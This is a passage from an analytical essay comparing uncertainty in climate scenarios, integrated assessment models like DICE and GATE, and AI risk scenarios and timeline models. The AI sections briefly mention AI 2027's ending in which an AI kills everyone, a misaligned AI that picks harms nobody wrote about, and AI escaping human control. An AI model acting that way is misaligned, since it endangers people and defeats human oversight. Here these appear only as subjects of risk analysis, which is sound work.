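Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied that scenarios are planning tools, not predictions, and that RCP8.5 was within 1% of actual cumulative emissions up to 2020 and was the closest match to projections for 2030. Hausfather and Peters objected that the match for 2030 depended on very uncertain estimates of emissions from land use. Even a perfect match would be weak evidence about 2100, because the RCPs had barely separated by 2020, however far apart they end up later.

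Michael Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, complained that a newspaper column had relied heavily on an earlier article by Hausfather to dismiss the need for rapid emissions cuts. That is a reason to present Hausfather's point carefully, but it doesn't affect how much coal people will burn. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but did not think this would achieve much.

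Hausfather and Peters were right about emissions late in the century. The scenario's developers gave no probability, so its users supplied their own, as Schneider had warned, and it was far too high.

RCP8.5 can still be useful for other purposes. A researcher who wants to know what 4°C of warming does to crops needs simulations that get that hot, however unlikely that much warming is this century. Sarofim and colleagues also found that the chance of exceeding a forcing of 8.5 W/m² was higher than the chance of exceeding the scenario's emissions, because forests, oceans and wetlands might absorb less carbon or release more methane than expected. The chance of exceeding that forcing was 0.5% in 2100, 7% in 2150 and 20% in 2300.

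### The scenarios for the next round

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the seven scenarios that climate modellers will use for the IPCC's next assessment.

| Scenario | What people do |
|---|---|
| High | Roll back current climate policies |
| High-to-Low | Follow High at first, then cut emissions to net zero by 2100 |
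| Medium | Continue current policies |
| Medium-to-Low | Delay, then reach net zero by the end of the century |
| Low | Keep warming likely below 2°C |
| Very Low | Keep warming as close to 1.5°C as is plausible |
| Low-to-Negative | Overshoot 1.5°C by more, then remove carbon dioxide from the air |

They call the emissions of SSP5-8.5 implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. The new High scenario has much lower emissions. Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, puts its total at 3,438 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, less than half the 7,380 billion in SSP5-8.5. The lowest of the old scenarios have also become unrealistic, because emissions have not fallen as those scenarios required.

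Van Vuuren and colleagues still decline to give probabilities because, they argue, the methods for estimating them involve judgements that researchers do not widely share. But they define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood", and expect researchers to find the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. This rough statement about probability seems a sensible compromise, since it gives users a reason not to treat High as the expected outcome and does not require anyone to know whether its chance is 1% or 5%.

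The top scenario is now lower, and central estimates of warming by 2100 run from about 1.5°C to almost 3.5°C. But *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the integrated assessment modellers' consortium (IAMC), notes that warming could still exceed 4°C because of uncertainty about the climate itself. The new design should also expose more of that uncertainty. In earlier rounds, most models received preset carbon dioxide concentrations. Most will now receive emissions and calculate the concentrations themselves, so the results will reflect differences in their estimates of how much carbon the land and ocean absorb.

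### Many models, few votes

An ensemble would be easier to interpret if its models were independent, but modelling centres borrow from one another. Norwegian, Italian and Taiwanese models use versions of an American atmosphere model, and Australian and Korean ones use a British one. Several European models share an ocean model. Even models with no code in common can share errors, because they all divide the planet into cells too large to represent individual clouds, and their developers compare them with the same observations.

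The damage can be calculated. Suppose that *N* models are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of the models is then only as accurate as the average of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent models.

| Number of models | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
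| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| No limit | no limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If 20 models each have a typical error of 1°C and their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of about 0.22°C. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average has a typical error of 0.58°C, and adding another 30 models of the same kind reduces it only to 0.56°C. The ensemble also looks more precise than it is, because an error that all the models share does not add to their spread. The models would typically differ from their average by about 0.84°C, which is less than their typical error of 1°C.

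One remedy is to give related models less weight. If four versions of one model give 5°C and two unrelated models give 3°C, the plain average is 4.3°C, but counting the four versions as one model gives 3.7°C. Deciding which models to group together is harder. The Norwegian model NorESM2 shares much of its atmosphere code with the American CESM2, yet its climate sensitivity is about 2.5°C, compared with more than 5°C for CESM2.

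### Models that warmed too fast

CESM2 was one of several models with a high climate sensitivity in the generation that the IPCC used for its 2021 report. About a fifth of that generation had a sensitivity above 5°C, the top of the 90% range that the IPCC had derived from other evidence. Some also simulated faster warming in recent decades than was observed. Earlier reports had based their temperature projections mostly on the spread of the models. For the 2021 report, the IPCC gave more weight to models that matched observed warming, and combined their results with those of a simple model adjusted to match the IPCC's own estimate of sensitivity.

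This worked for global temperature, but many researchers who study the effects of warming kept averaging all the models. In 2022 Hausfather and four colleagues warned about this "hot model" problem in *Nature*. They suggested choosing models whose response to rising carbon dioxide was within the IPCC's likely range, or describing the effects of a given amount of warming regardless of when it happens. A model that reaches 2°C of warming ten years too early may still simulate a 2°C world quite well.

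High sensitivity is unlikely but possible, so the IPCC did not discard the hot models altogether. Although they were poor guides to the average outcome, it used some of them to illustrate what very high warming would be like.

### Scenarios for AI

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems automate programming in early 2027 and become far more capable than humans by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, the company keeps racing against China and its AI kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people survive.

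The scenario in "AI 2027" is too detailed to be very likely as a whole. If it depended on 20 developments that each had a 90% chance given the ones before, the chance of all 20 would be 12%. The title also misled some readers into taking one possible path for the expected one, as happened with RCP8.5. The authors thought 2027 was about the most likely single year, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and some of the others had later medians.

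*Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, took a broader approach, modeled partly on the SSPs. It began with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions. These include whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, whether someone finds a reliable way to align very capable systems, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, among them the United States, China and the EU, agree to restrict development.

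Nine such questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then sorted the rest into about ten types. The four exclusions it describes in detail would still leave 210 combinations, so most of the reduction came from judgement about what mattered.

The resulting set of scenarios is not a probability distribution. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful models are freely available but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered misuse more relevant to policy, though it did not think these futures unlikely. Policy relevance is a good reason to leave a scenario out of a planning exercise, but a reader who estimated probabilities by counting the remaining scenarios would conclude that freely available models always lead to disaster.

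The UK government used a similar method to write its scenarios for 2030. In February 2026, the OECD published four scenarios in which AI progress by 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Someone who treated these as equally likely would give acceleration a 25% chance. If the OECD had split "slows" into two scenarios, one caused by a chip shortage and one by a data shortage, the same person would give acceleration a 20% chance.

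These scenario sets are not independent. The Centre for Future Generations lists an earlier story by Kokotajlo among its influences, exchanged feedback with the *AI 2027* team, and met regularly with other scenario writers. This contact probably improved the scenarios, but it also makes agreement between them weaker evidence than it looks.

Climate researchers can separate people's choices from the planet's response, but the nine questions mix choices, such as whether countries sign a treaty, with facts about the technology, such as whether a method of alignment works. The scenario writers have to assume an answer about alignment because no tested model can calculate one.

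### Timeline models

Timeline models, which estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, are the closest equivalent to a model ensemble for AI. Many start from computing power. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model estimated how much computation it would take to train AI that could transform the economy, and when someone could afford it. Tom Davidson built on her work in 2023 to study how fast the transition would be. Computing power is also a main driver in the economic model GATE.

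Such models usually work with effective computing power, which also counts better algorithms. If the requirement is *R*, today's largest training run is *C*, and the amount grows by a factor of *k* each year, the time left is

$$t = \frac{\log(R/C)}{\log k}$$

If three models put *R* at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 times *C*, and all assume tenfold growth a year, their estimates are three, four and five years. These span only two years, but if growth is really about threefold a year, the correct answers are roughly six, eight and ten years, all later than the longest estimate. The ensemble's spread reflects the disagreement about *R* but not the possible error in *k*.

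The forecasts behind *AI 2027* had a similar weakness. They came from two models, and an assumption the models shared mattered more than the choice between them. One model extended the trend in the length of tasks AI could complete, and the other estimated the gaps between doing well on tests and doing real work. Both included the assumption that AI would speed up its own development well before it could fully automate programming. In December 2025 the team released a new model that put full automation about three years later, mainly because it included less of this early speed-up.

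In 2025, a critic who writes as titotal found another assumption to which the first model's results were sensitive. In some runs, each doubling of task length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. The 20th ends after 44 months and the 40th after 49, so a task a million times longer takes only five more months to reach. With a constant doubling time, those 20 extra doublings would take 100 months. The date predicted in these runs therefore depended very little on how hard the final task was.

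Forecasters can test AI timeline models against intermediate results, such as the length of tasks AI systems can complete, much as climate scientists compared their models with recent warming. A model that predicts these lengths badly for two years deserves less weight. But predicting them well would not show that the model is right about how much a given AI ability speeds up research.

### Imagining harms, then pricing them

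These scenarios cover only what somebody thought of. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) called this gap "completeness" uncertainty and described it as impossible to quantify or eliminate. Carpenter and colleagues think it is the central problem for AI, and propose a procedure called "dark speculation" to lengthen the list of imagined harms.

Scenario sets for AI risk draw on terrorism insurance. A US government programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing from the southwest. No attack like this has happened, but the detail lets an insurer look up which nearby buildings and workers it covers.

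In the AI version, one group writes a similarly specific story. For example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent that is cheap to make, produces it in a borrowed laboratory, and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars during a winter rush hour. Insurance underwriters then estimate how often this would happen and how much it would cost. An agency adds the result to its running total, publishes the story and the estimates, and commissions the next story.

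If an event happens *λ* times a year on average and costs *ξ* each time, the expected yearly loss is *λξ*. An analyst who would have thought of it anyway with probability *π* underestimates the loss on average by

$$(1-\pi)\lambda\xi$$

Suppose the writers produce three stories, with yearly chances of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000 and losses of $50 billion, $200 billion and $1 trillion, respectively. The expected loss is $250 million a year. If *π* is 0.4 for each, an analyst without the stories would miss $150 million of that expected loss on average.

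This assumes that the underwriters are right on average. If their probabilities were all ten times too high, the estimate would be $2.5 billion, and the error would be 15 times as large as the one from missing stories. The terrorism programme shows that underwriters can estimate the losses from an attack they have never seen, but it is little help in checking their probabilities because it mainly collects loss estimates.

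Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and underwriters separate partly for this reason. The writers can then be as imaginative as they like, and the underwriters, who have no stake in the story, can give it a probability close to zero. This principle is sound, but most AI scenario projects do not follow it. Carpenter and colleagues also argue that it would temper excessive alarm, but they assume that the underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined disaster grows. The errors seem at least as likely to grow, since insurers have the least experience with the largest losses.

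The model also assumes that the average loss is finite, which excludes the infinite average loss that worried Weitzman. It treats disasters as occurring independently, although one successful attack may inspire others, a problem Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that a misaligned AI system might choose a harm precisely because nobody had written about it, so they suggest keeping some of the stories secret.

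The method is most promising for harms like the subway attack, which have a cost that insurers can estimate and steps that someone can interrupt. A security agency could use the story to decide which chemicals to monitor, even if it ignored the probability. The method is less promising for extinction, which has no cost that insurers can estimate.

### A world without safety work

Malcolm Sharpe, a reader, raised a more basic objection on the discussion page of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter in which Narayanan and Kapoor criticised extinction probabilities. He argued that policymakers need to know what would happen without a policy. For asteroids they can leave human action out of the estimate, and for climate they can imagine a world without efforts to cut emissions. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. Sharpe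 concluded that the probabilistic approach is "entirely useless" because there is no clean baseline without safety work.

He is right that a baseline in which AI becomes much more capable and nobody tries to control it is unrealistic. But he overstates the contrast with climate. Companies also save fuel and build solar farms because it is profitable, so climate researchers can't cleanly separate business from climate policy either. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* explains that nobody knows how much the world would have warmed without policy. Progress so far has reduced expected warming in 2100 by 1.7°C if the baseline is RCP8.5, but by only about 0.7°C if it is the average of the no-policy scenarios.

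Policymakers don't need a baseline that assumes no safety work if they compare two policies that people might actually adopt. Suppose experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% under current rules and 2.5% if governments also required outside testing. The testing rule would then lower the risk by half a percentage point. The new Medium climate scenario, which continues current policies, can serve as the starting point for similar comparisons.

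Sharpe's objection is much stronger against a single p(doom), which mixes the danger with a guess about how people will respond to it. A p(doom) of 3% could mean that AI is fairly safe, or that it is very dangerous but governments will probably act in time. Those two views have opposite implications for someone deciding whether to act. To tell them apart, forecasters have to state which policies they are assuming and then estimate the risk again under different ones.

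## Integrated assessment models and the damage function

Comparing two policies requires estimating what each would cost and how much harm it would prevent. Climate economists do this with integrated assessment models (IAMs), which represent how the economy affects the climate and how the climate affects the economy. Governments have used the results to decide how much it is worth paying to avoid emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. Many arguments about these models concern the damage function, the equation that estimates the economic loss from a given amount of warming.

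### How DICE works

Nordhaus has been revising DICE since about 1990. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the 2023 version, which treats the world as a single economy and advances in five-year steps.

In each step, people use capital and labour to produce output, and production causes emissions. Emissions per dollar of output fall at first by 1.5% a year as technology improves. The share of the carbon dioxide that stays in the air grows as the land and oceans fill up. The higher concentration warms the planet after a delay, with a climate sensitivity of 3°C. Warming then destroys a share of output, *Ω*, and people spend another share, *Λ*, on cutting emissions. What they have left to consume or invest is

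$$Q = (1-\Lambda)(1-\Omega)\,A K^{0.3} L^{0.7}$$

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is productivity.

An imaginary planner chooses how much the world saves and what fraction *μ* of its emissions it cuts. In 2020 the cost of cutting them was

$$\Lambda = 0.109\,\mu^{2.6}$$

so halving emissions would have taken 1.8% of output and eliminating them 11%. Better technology lowers the cost of eliminating them to 2.7% by 2100. The planner looks for the path with the most welfare in total, and counts an extra dollar for less the later people live and the richer they are.

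| Policy | Emissions cut in 2050 | Emissions cut in 2100 | Warming by 2100 | Gain over current policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 10% | 22% | 3.6°C | none |
| Paris pledges, extended | 27% | 57% | about 3.1°C | $85 trillion |
| Planner's best policy | 39% | 84% | 2.6°C | $120 trillion |
| Limit of 2°C | 55% | 99% | at most 2°C | $107 trillion |

The last column is the present value of all future consumption, minus its value under current policy. The planner's best policy allows 2.6°C of warming because cutting another tonne of emissions would cost more than the damage it prevents. The figures all assume that every country takes part and charges the same price for emissions, an assumption that Barrage and Nordhaus call highly optimistic.

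### The price of one more tonne

The social cost of carbon is the value, in today's money, of the consumption lost because of one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. In effect, an economist runs the model with and without the extra tonne, then adds up the difference in consumption.

A rough version needs only a few numbers. According to the IPCC's Sixth Assessment, a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.45°C, so one tonne adds 0.45 trillionths of a degree. The damage function in DICE is

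$$\Omega = 0.003467\,T^2$$

where *T* is warming in °C. At 2°C, damage rises at a rate of 2 × 0.003467 × 2, or about 1.4% of output per degree. If the world produces $150 trillion a year, the extra tonne therefore costs about 94 cents a year.

That loss lasts for centuries and grows with the economy. If it grows by 2% a year and the discount rate, the rate at which later losses count for less, is 5%, the total is 0.94/(0.05 − 0.02), or $31. With a discount rate of 3%, it is $94. At the same rates, DICE gives $32 and $87 for a tonne emitted in 2020. The close match is partly luck, because warming and growth both change over time in the full model.

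The standard DICE estimate of the social cost of CO2 is $66 per ton. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) estimates $185, with a 90% range of $44 to $413. The US government was using $51 at the time. But the $185 estimate assumes a discount rate of 2%, and DICE gives $176 at that rate and $485 at 1%. Economists can therefore seem to disagree about the climate when they actually disagree about discounting.

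### Two curves for damage

To build their damage function, Barrage and Nordhaus first estimated the damage from 3°C of warming. They derived a figure of 1.6% of output from published studies, then added 1 percentage point for tipping points and, as a judgement, half a point for everything the studies leave out, such as extreme weather, lost species and social unrest. The total of 3.1% is nearly twice the figure in the previous version of DICE. They then assumed that damage grows with the square of temperature. In the working-paper version, *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2023), they put a "warning label" on the equation for large temperature increases, because they had fitted it to estimates for 1 to 4°C.

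In 2012 Weitzman proposed a function that behaves much like a quadratic at low temperatures and very differently at high ones. The share of output that remains is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{T}{20.46}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{T}{6.081}\right)^{6.754}}$$

Without the last term, this is the kind of quadratic Nordhaus had used. The last term has little effect at 2°C, but with it, only half of output remains at 6°C.

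| Warming | Loss without the last term | Loss in DICE-2023 | Loss in Weitzman's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 3.7% | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 12°C | 26% | 50% | 99% |

No plausible amount of data from a world 2 or 3°C warmer would show whether DICE's or Weitzman's damage function is right at 6°C. Neither was based on evidence about warming that high, but DICE's quadratic function leads to some strange conclusions. If consumption would otherwise grow by 1.5% a year for two centuries, people would end up about 20 times as rich as they are now. With the DICE function, 12°C of warming would still leave them ten times as rich as now, even though the heat would at times be deadly across much of the inhabited world. With Weitzman's function, they would have a fifth of today's consumption.

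The choice of damage function matters even when extreme warming is unlikely. Suppose there is a 90% chance of 3°C, a 9% chance of 6°C and a 1% chance of 12°C. With relative risk aversion of 2, people should give up at most 5% of their consumption to prevent all this warming if the DICE function is right, but 53% if Weitzman's is. With Weitzman's function, the 1% chance of 12°C accounts for nearly nine tenths of the expected loss of welfare. A standard run of DICE uses a single value for climate sensitivity, so it leaves out the small chance of extreme warming.

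### Pindyck's case against the models

Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called IAMs "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". One of his complaints was that modellers can get almost any answer by choosing the inputs. In the simplest case, the discount rate is

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

where *δ* is how much less people's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future, *η* is relative risk aversion and *g* is the growth of consumption. Nordhaus had used 1.5% for *δ* and 2 for *η*. The British economist Nicholas Stern, who led a government review of climate economics, had used about zero and 1. With growth of 2%, their discount rates are 5.5% and 2%, so $1 million of damage a century from now is worth $4,700 today to Nordhaus and $138,000 to Stern. Nordhaus's social cost of carbon was around $20 or less, and Stern's was above $200. Pindyck thought that either would have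 reached the other's conclusion from the other's assumptions, and that economics could not say how much future generations should count.

Pindyck described damage functions as "completely made up". Modellers chose parameters that matched common opinion about moderate warming. Nordhaus had supported his parameters by citing an IPCC estimate of 1 to 5% of GDP for 4°C, but the IPCC had taken that estimate from a survey of IAMs. Pindyck also thought that warming was more likely to slow growth than to reduce output by a fixed share. Slower growth compounds, so a fall from 2% to 1.8% leaves people 18% poorer after a century, whereas a 3% cut in output leaves them 3% poorer.

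His most serious criticism was that the models provide no information about catastrophe, which he considered the main influence on the social cost of carbon. He still favored acting now, comparing emissions cuts to buying insurance, and saw a case for starting with a carbon tax at the US government's estimate of that cost and adjusting it later.

Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger (2024), in *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling*, reply that better data, faster methods of solving the models and closer links to climate science have weakened this critique over the past decade. For example, Simon Dietz and colleagues found in 2021 that most economic models had too long a delay between emissions and warming, and Barrage and Nordhaus rebuilt that part of DICE. Pindyck had also suspected that the strength of climate feedbacks might be unknowable, and researchers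 have since halved the range for climate sensitivity.

These improvements are real, but most are in the parts of the model that physicists can check. Pindyck's objection still applies to damage from extreme warming, because nobody has observed an economy at 6°C and faster computers cannot change that. Barrage and Nordhaus still say that their damage function is unsuitable above about 4°C.

### Asking experts instead

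Pindyck proposed asking experts for plausible probabilities of a catastrophic loss instead of using a detailed model. He pointed to the Cold War, when analysts had no data on nuclear war between the superpowers but still had to judge whether arms control was worthwhile.

He later ran such a survey, described in a 2018 draft of *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*. He asked experts how likely various economic outcomes of climate change were, without asking them to model the causes, and how much emissions would have to fall to avert the extreme ones. Dividing the value of averting those extreme outcomes by the size of the cut gives an average social cost of carbon. If averting them is worth $150 trillion and requires a cut of 1.5 trillion tonnes, the average is $100 a tonne. DICE, by contrast, estimates the cost of one more tonne.

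The first version, *The social cost of carbon revisited* (2016), reports estimates of $200 a tonne or more, with large differences between experts. When Pindyck removed outliers and kept only experts who were very confident in their answers, the figure fell to between $80 and $100.

The survey has the advantage of making the judgement visible, where an equation hides it, but the judgement is no better informed. Some of the experts had presumably formed their views by reading IAM studies, so their answers could reintroduce the circularity Pindyck complained about. Cooke's calibration questions would have tested whether the more confident experts were also more accurate.

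### Setting a limit on warming

In *The economics of immense risk, urgent action and radical change* (2022), Stern, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor objected to the foundations of IAMs as well as the numbers used in them. They argued that the flaws in these foundations matter most when the risks are extreme and the response requires remaking the economy. Stern and Stiglitz would rather have governments choose a limit on warming, based on the danger of exceeding it, and then look for the best way to stay within it.

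The review *Challenges and innovations in the economic evaluation of the risks of climate change* (Rising, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) lists harms that are hard to price, including famine, conflict, mass migration and failures that spread from one system to another. It warns that leaving them out can mislead policymakers about how urgent the problem is. But it also cites Gilbert Metcalf, James Stock and John Weyant, among others, who defend the models as a way to bring together different disciplines and opposing views.

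Barrage and Nordhaus argue that a model that copied every detail of the world would be impossible to build, and less useful than a simple one for seeing a basic trade-off such as consumption now against consumption later. Their results can help even someone who distrusts their damage function. In the first table above, the 2°C limit yields about $12 trillion less than the planner's best policy, or about 0.2% of the present value of all future consumption. We can use DICE to estimate this cost of precaution without knowing what happens at 6°C. Anyone who gives Weitzman's function even a modest chance of being right would probably consider the cost low.

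The carbon price calculated with DICE is too low if countries cooperate less well than the model assumes. The price also depends on the temperature limit. Barrage and Nordhaus found no realistic path to 1.5°C, because it would require either a 75% fall in output or an implausibly fast cut in emissions.

### Shocks and tipping points

Many IAM studies deal with uncertainty by running the model thousands of times with different parameters. Rising and colleagues point out that this is a flawed way to find the best policy, because the planner in each run knows the parameters. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and preventing a catastrophe requires cutting emissions by at least 20% in one and at least 80% in the other. Solving each case separately and averaging the answers gives a cut of 50%, which is more than the first world needs and too little to prevent the catastrophe in the second.

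In newer models, the planner sets policy without knowing which scenario is true and adjusts it after learning more. Yongyang Cai, Kenneth Judd and Thomas Lontzek built a version of DICE that works this way. Others have added tipping points that occur at random times, so the planner cuts emissions partly to lower the chance of crossing a threshold.

Tipping points can greatly increase the social cost of carbon. In the earlier example, a tonne costs 94 cents a year. Suppose each trillion tonnes also adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a tipping point that permanently destroys 10% of output. In a $150 trillion economy, one tonne then adds 75 cents a year in expected losses, assuming the tipping would happen immediately. With a discount rate of 5% and growth of 2%, the social cost of carbon rises from $31 to about $56.

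This corrects the planner's reasoning but requires two more guesses: how quickly the chance of tipping rises with emissions, and how much would be lost. Researchers have at least some physical evidence about the first.

### A retracted estimate

Economists have tried to replace guesses about damage with measurements. They often compare how a region's economy performs in ordinary and unusually hot years, then project the difference into a warmer future. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) did this for more than 1,600 regions. In *Nature* in April 2024, they predicted that climate change would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049.

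A *Nature* paper projecting high costs of climate change was retracted in December 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Authors retract Nature paper projecting high costs of climate change* (2025). *Nature* had published two critiques of it that August. In one, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang traced much of the result to faulty data from Uzbekistan. Without that country's data, the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% of output to 23%. According to the other critique, conditions in neighbouring regions are correlated, so the study overcounted its independent observations and understated its uncertainty.

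*Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (PIK, 2025) explains that *Nature* judged the authors' revisions too large for a correction and that the authors would submit a new version. The retraction did not involve misconduct. In a statement to Retraction Watch, PIK (2025) said the authors broadly agreed with the critics but stood by the study's qualitative conclusions, including that the damage outweighs the cost of ambitious climate policy.

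By then, the Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central banks and financial supervisors, had just used the estimate to update its climate scenarios, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*. The institute correctly argues that a dispute over the size of the damage does not remove the threat, but anyone using the estimate to set a carbon price or stress-test a bank needs to know the size.

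The error was in the part of the damage function for which economists have the most data, and one country's data still changed the estimate by a factor of nearly three. Critics could find the error because they had the data and could repeat the analysis, which nobody could do for an estimate of damages at 6°C.

### An integrated assessment model for AI

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) applies the name and form of an IAM to AI, following a chain much like the one in DICE. Investment buys chips and better algorithms, which determine effective computing power. As that power grows, AI can perform a larger share of work tasks, and perform them more cheaply. Automation raises output, and people invest part of the gain in more AI. A planner divides output between consumption and investment to maximize the present value of consumption.

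The chain in DICE leads to a loss, whereas the chain in GATE leads only to higher output. None of GATE's three parts or two optional extensions includes a way for AI to cause a catastrophe. One extension models investors who are uncertain how much computing power automation will take and who update their beliefs as they see results. The other accounts for research benefits that go to people other than the investor. A planner who ignores those benefits invests too little in AI.

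In its discussion of limitations, Epoch AI acknowledges many omissions, including scarce training data, workers' difficulty changing jobs, competition between companies, and bottlenecks that could slow growth. It does not mention that catastrophic loss is also left out.

That omission determines the answers to some policy questions before anyone runs the model. Users can cap large training runs or tax chips in GATE, but because computing power does no harm in the model, these measures can only reduce the planner's total. Likewise, an economist who set damage to zero in DICE would find that the social cost of carbon was zero and that nobody should pay to cut emissions. GATE can help estimate how fast automation might spread, but not whether slowing AI down would be worthwhile.

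GATE could still estimate the cost of a cap on training, but the reduction in risk would have to be estimated separately. By Jones's figures, a life is worth about 4.5 times the consumption in it. If a run of GATE showed that the cap would cost people 1% of their lifetime consumption, the cap would be worthwhile if it reduced their risk of death by more than about 0.22 percentage points.

Two limitations that Epoch AI does list also bear on catastrophe. GATE has a single planner with no competitors, whereas real companies might cut corners on safety to get ahead. It also leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, partly because including it often makes future consumption unlimited. The benefit of AI could then be infinite, as it was for one of Growiec and Prettner's planners.

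### Two curves that agree today

To add catastrophe to a model like GATE, an economist would need a curve that links AI capability to risk, as the damage function links warming to loss. Let *x* be capability, with today's systems at 1, and let the risk be the chance that deploying AI of that capability causes a catastrophe. Here are two invented curves, in percentage points, for *x* up to 10:

$$r_1 = 0.1x \qquad\qquad r_2 = 0.1x + 0.0001x^5$$

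Suppose also that the benefits of each unit of capability are worth accepting 0.3 percentage points of risk.

| Capability | Risk on the gentle curve | Risk on the steep curve | Risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1001% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.203% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.81% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1% | 11% | 3% |

On the gentle curve, the net benefit rises with every level, so a planner who believed in that curve would go straight to level 10 and consider any cap wasteful. The best level on the steep curve is about 4.5. A planner who believed in the steep curve would support a cap there, and would rather keep today's AI forever than go to level 10.

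Researchers could hardly use evidence from today's systems to decide between these planners' curves. Even if they could count catastrophes in many comparable worlds, they would need about 4 billion worlds to distinguish the two curves at level 1. At level 5, about 2,000 worlds would be enough, but between 10 and 16 of them would end in catastrophe. Researchers would do better to test directly for the mechanism that makes the second curve steep, such as a capability that lets AI systems escape human control.

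This problem is easier for climate modellers because DICE projects 3.6°C of warming by 2100 under current policy, which is still within the 1 to 4°C range for which Barrage and Nordhaus fitted their damage function. A risk curve fitted to current AI would be applied outside its fitted range as soon as developers released a much more capable system.

A planner who doesn't know which curve is right can average them. With even odds, the best level is about 5.3. With a 10% chance that the steep curve is right, it is about 8. The planner's choice therefore depends on a probability that the evidence barely constrains.

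The planner in DICE can also pay to cut emissions, at a cost that Barrage and Nordhaus took from detailed energy models. The equivalent for AI would be the cost of making a system of a given capability safer, which nobody has measured. The value of making it safer is easier to work out. If the steep curve were right and safety research could remove 90% of its extra term, the best level would rise from 4.5 to about 8. The gain would be worth 0.56 percentage points of risk, so at Jones's value of life, people should be willing to pay up to about 2.5% of their lifetime consumption for the research.

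## How official assessments express uncertainty

Policymakers usually read an official assessment, in which a panel of experts summarises the evidence behind a risk estimate, rather than the raw evidence. The panel has to convey both how likely an outcome is and how good the evidence for that judgement is, because the same probability can rest on strong or weak evidence. Someone might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin they have tossed 10,000 times and to a bent coin they have never tossed, but tossing each coin ten times would probably change only the second estimate.

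### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC's *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2010) gives authors a separate scale for each. The likelihood scale ties words to probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100% |
| Very likely | 90 to 100% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% |

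The confidence scale is qualitative, with five levels from very low to very high. Authors judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement is low, medium or high, then combine the two judgments to choose a level. Agreement among a few studies therefore leads to lower confidence than the same agreement among many independent ones. Authors may give a probability without a confidence level only if their confidence is high or very high.

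The IPCC's 2021 report uses both the likelihood and confidence scales for the Atlantic overturning circulation. It calls a weakening this century very likely, which means a probability of at least 90%. It expresses medium confidence that the circulation will not collapse abruptly before 2100, but gives no probability for a collapse. For climate sensitivity, it combines the scales, giving a very likely range of 2 to 5°C with high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper end. Quoting only the range omits the greater uncertainty about the upper end, which is the more dangerous one.

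The scales overlapped more in the past. Under the guidance for the 2007 report, "medium confidence" meant about a 5 in 10 chance of being correct. A reader who applied that meaning to the Atlantic finding would think a collapse was as likely as not. The IPCC's *Annex A* (2010) lists a clearer distinction between the scales as one aim of the new guidance.

### How readers interpret the words

In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues had 223 people read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probabilities its authors had in mind. Many estimates fell outside the IPCC's ranges, even when people could consult its table for converting verbal terms into probabilities.

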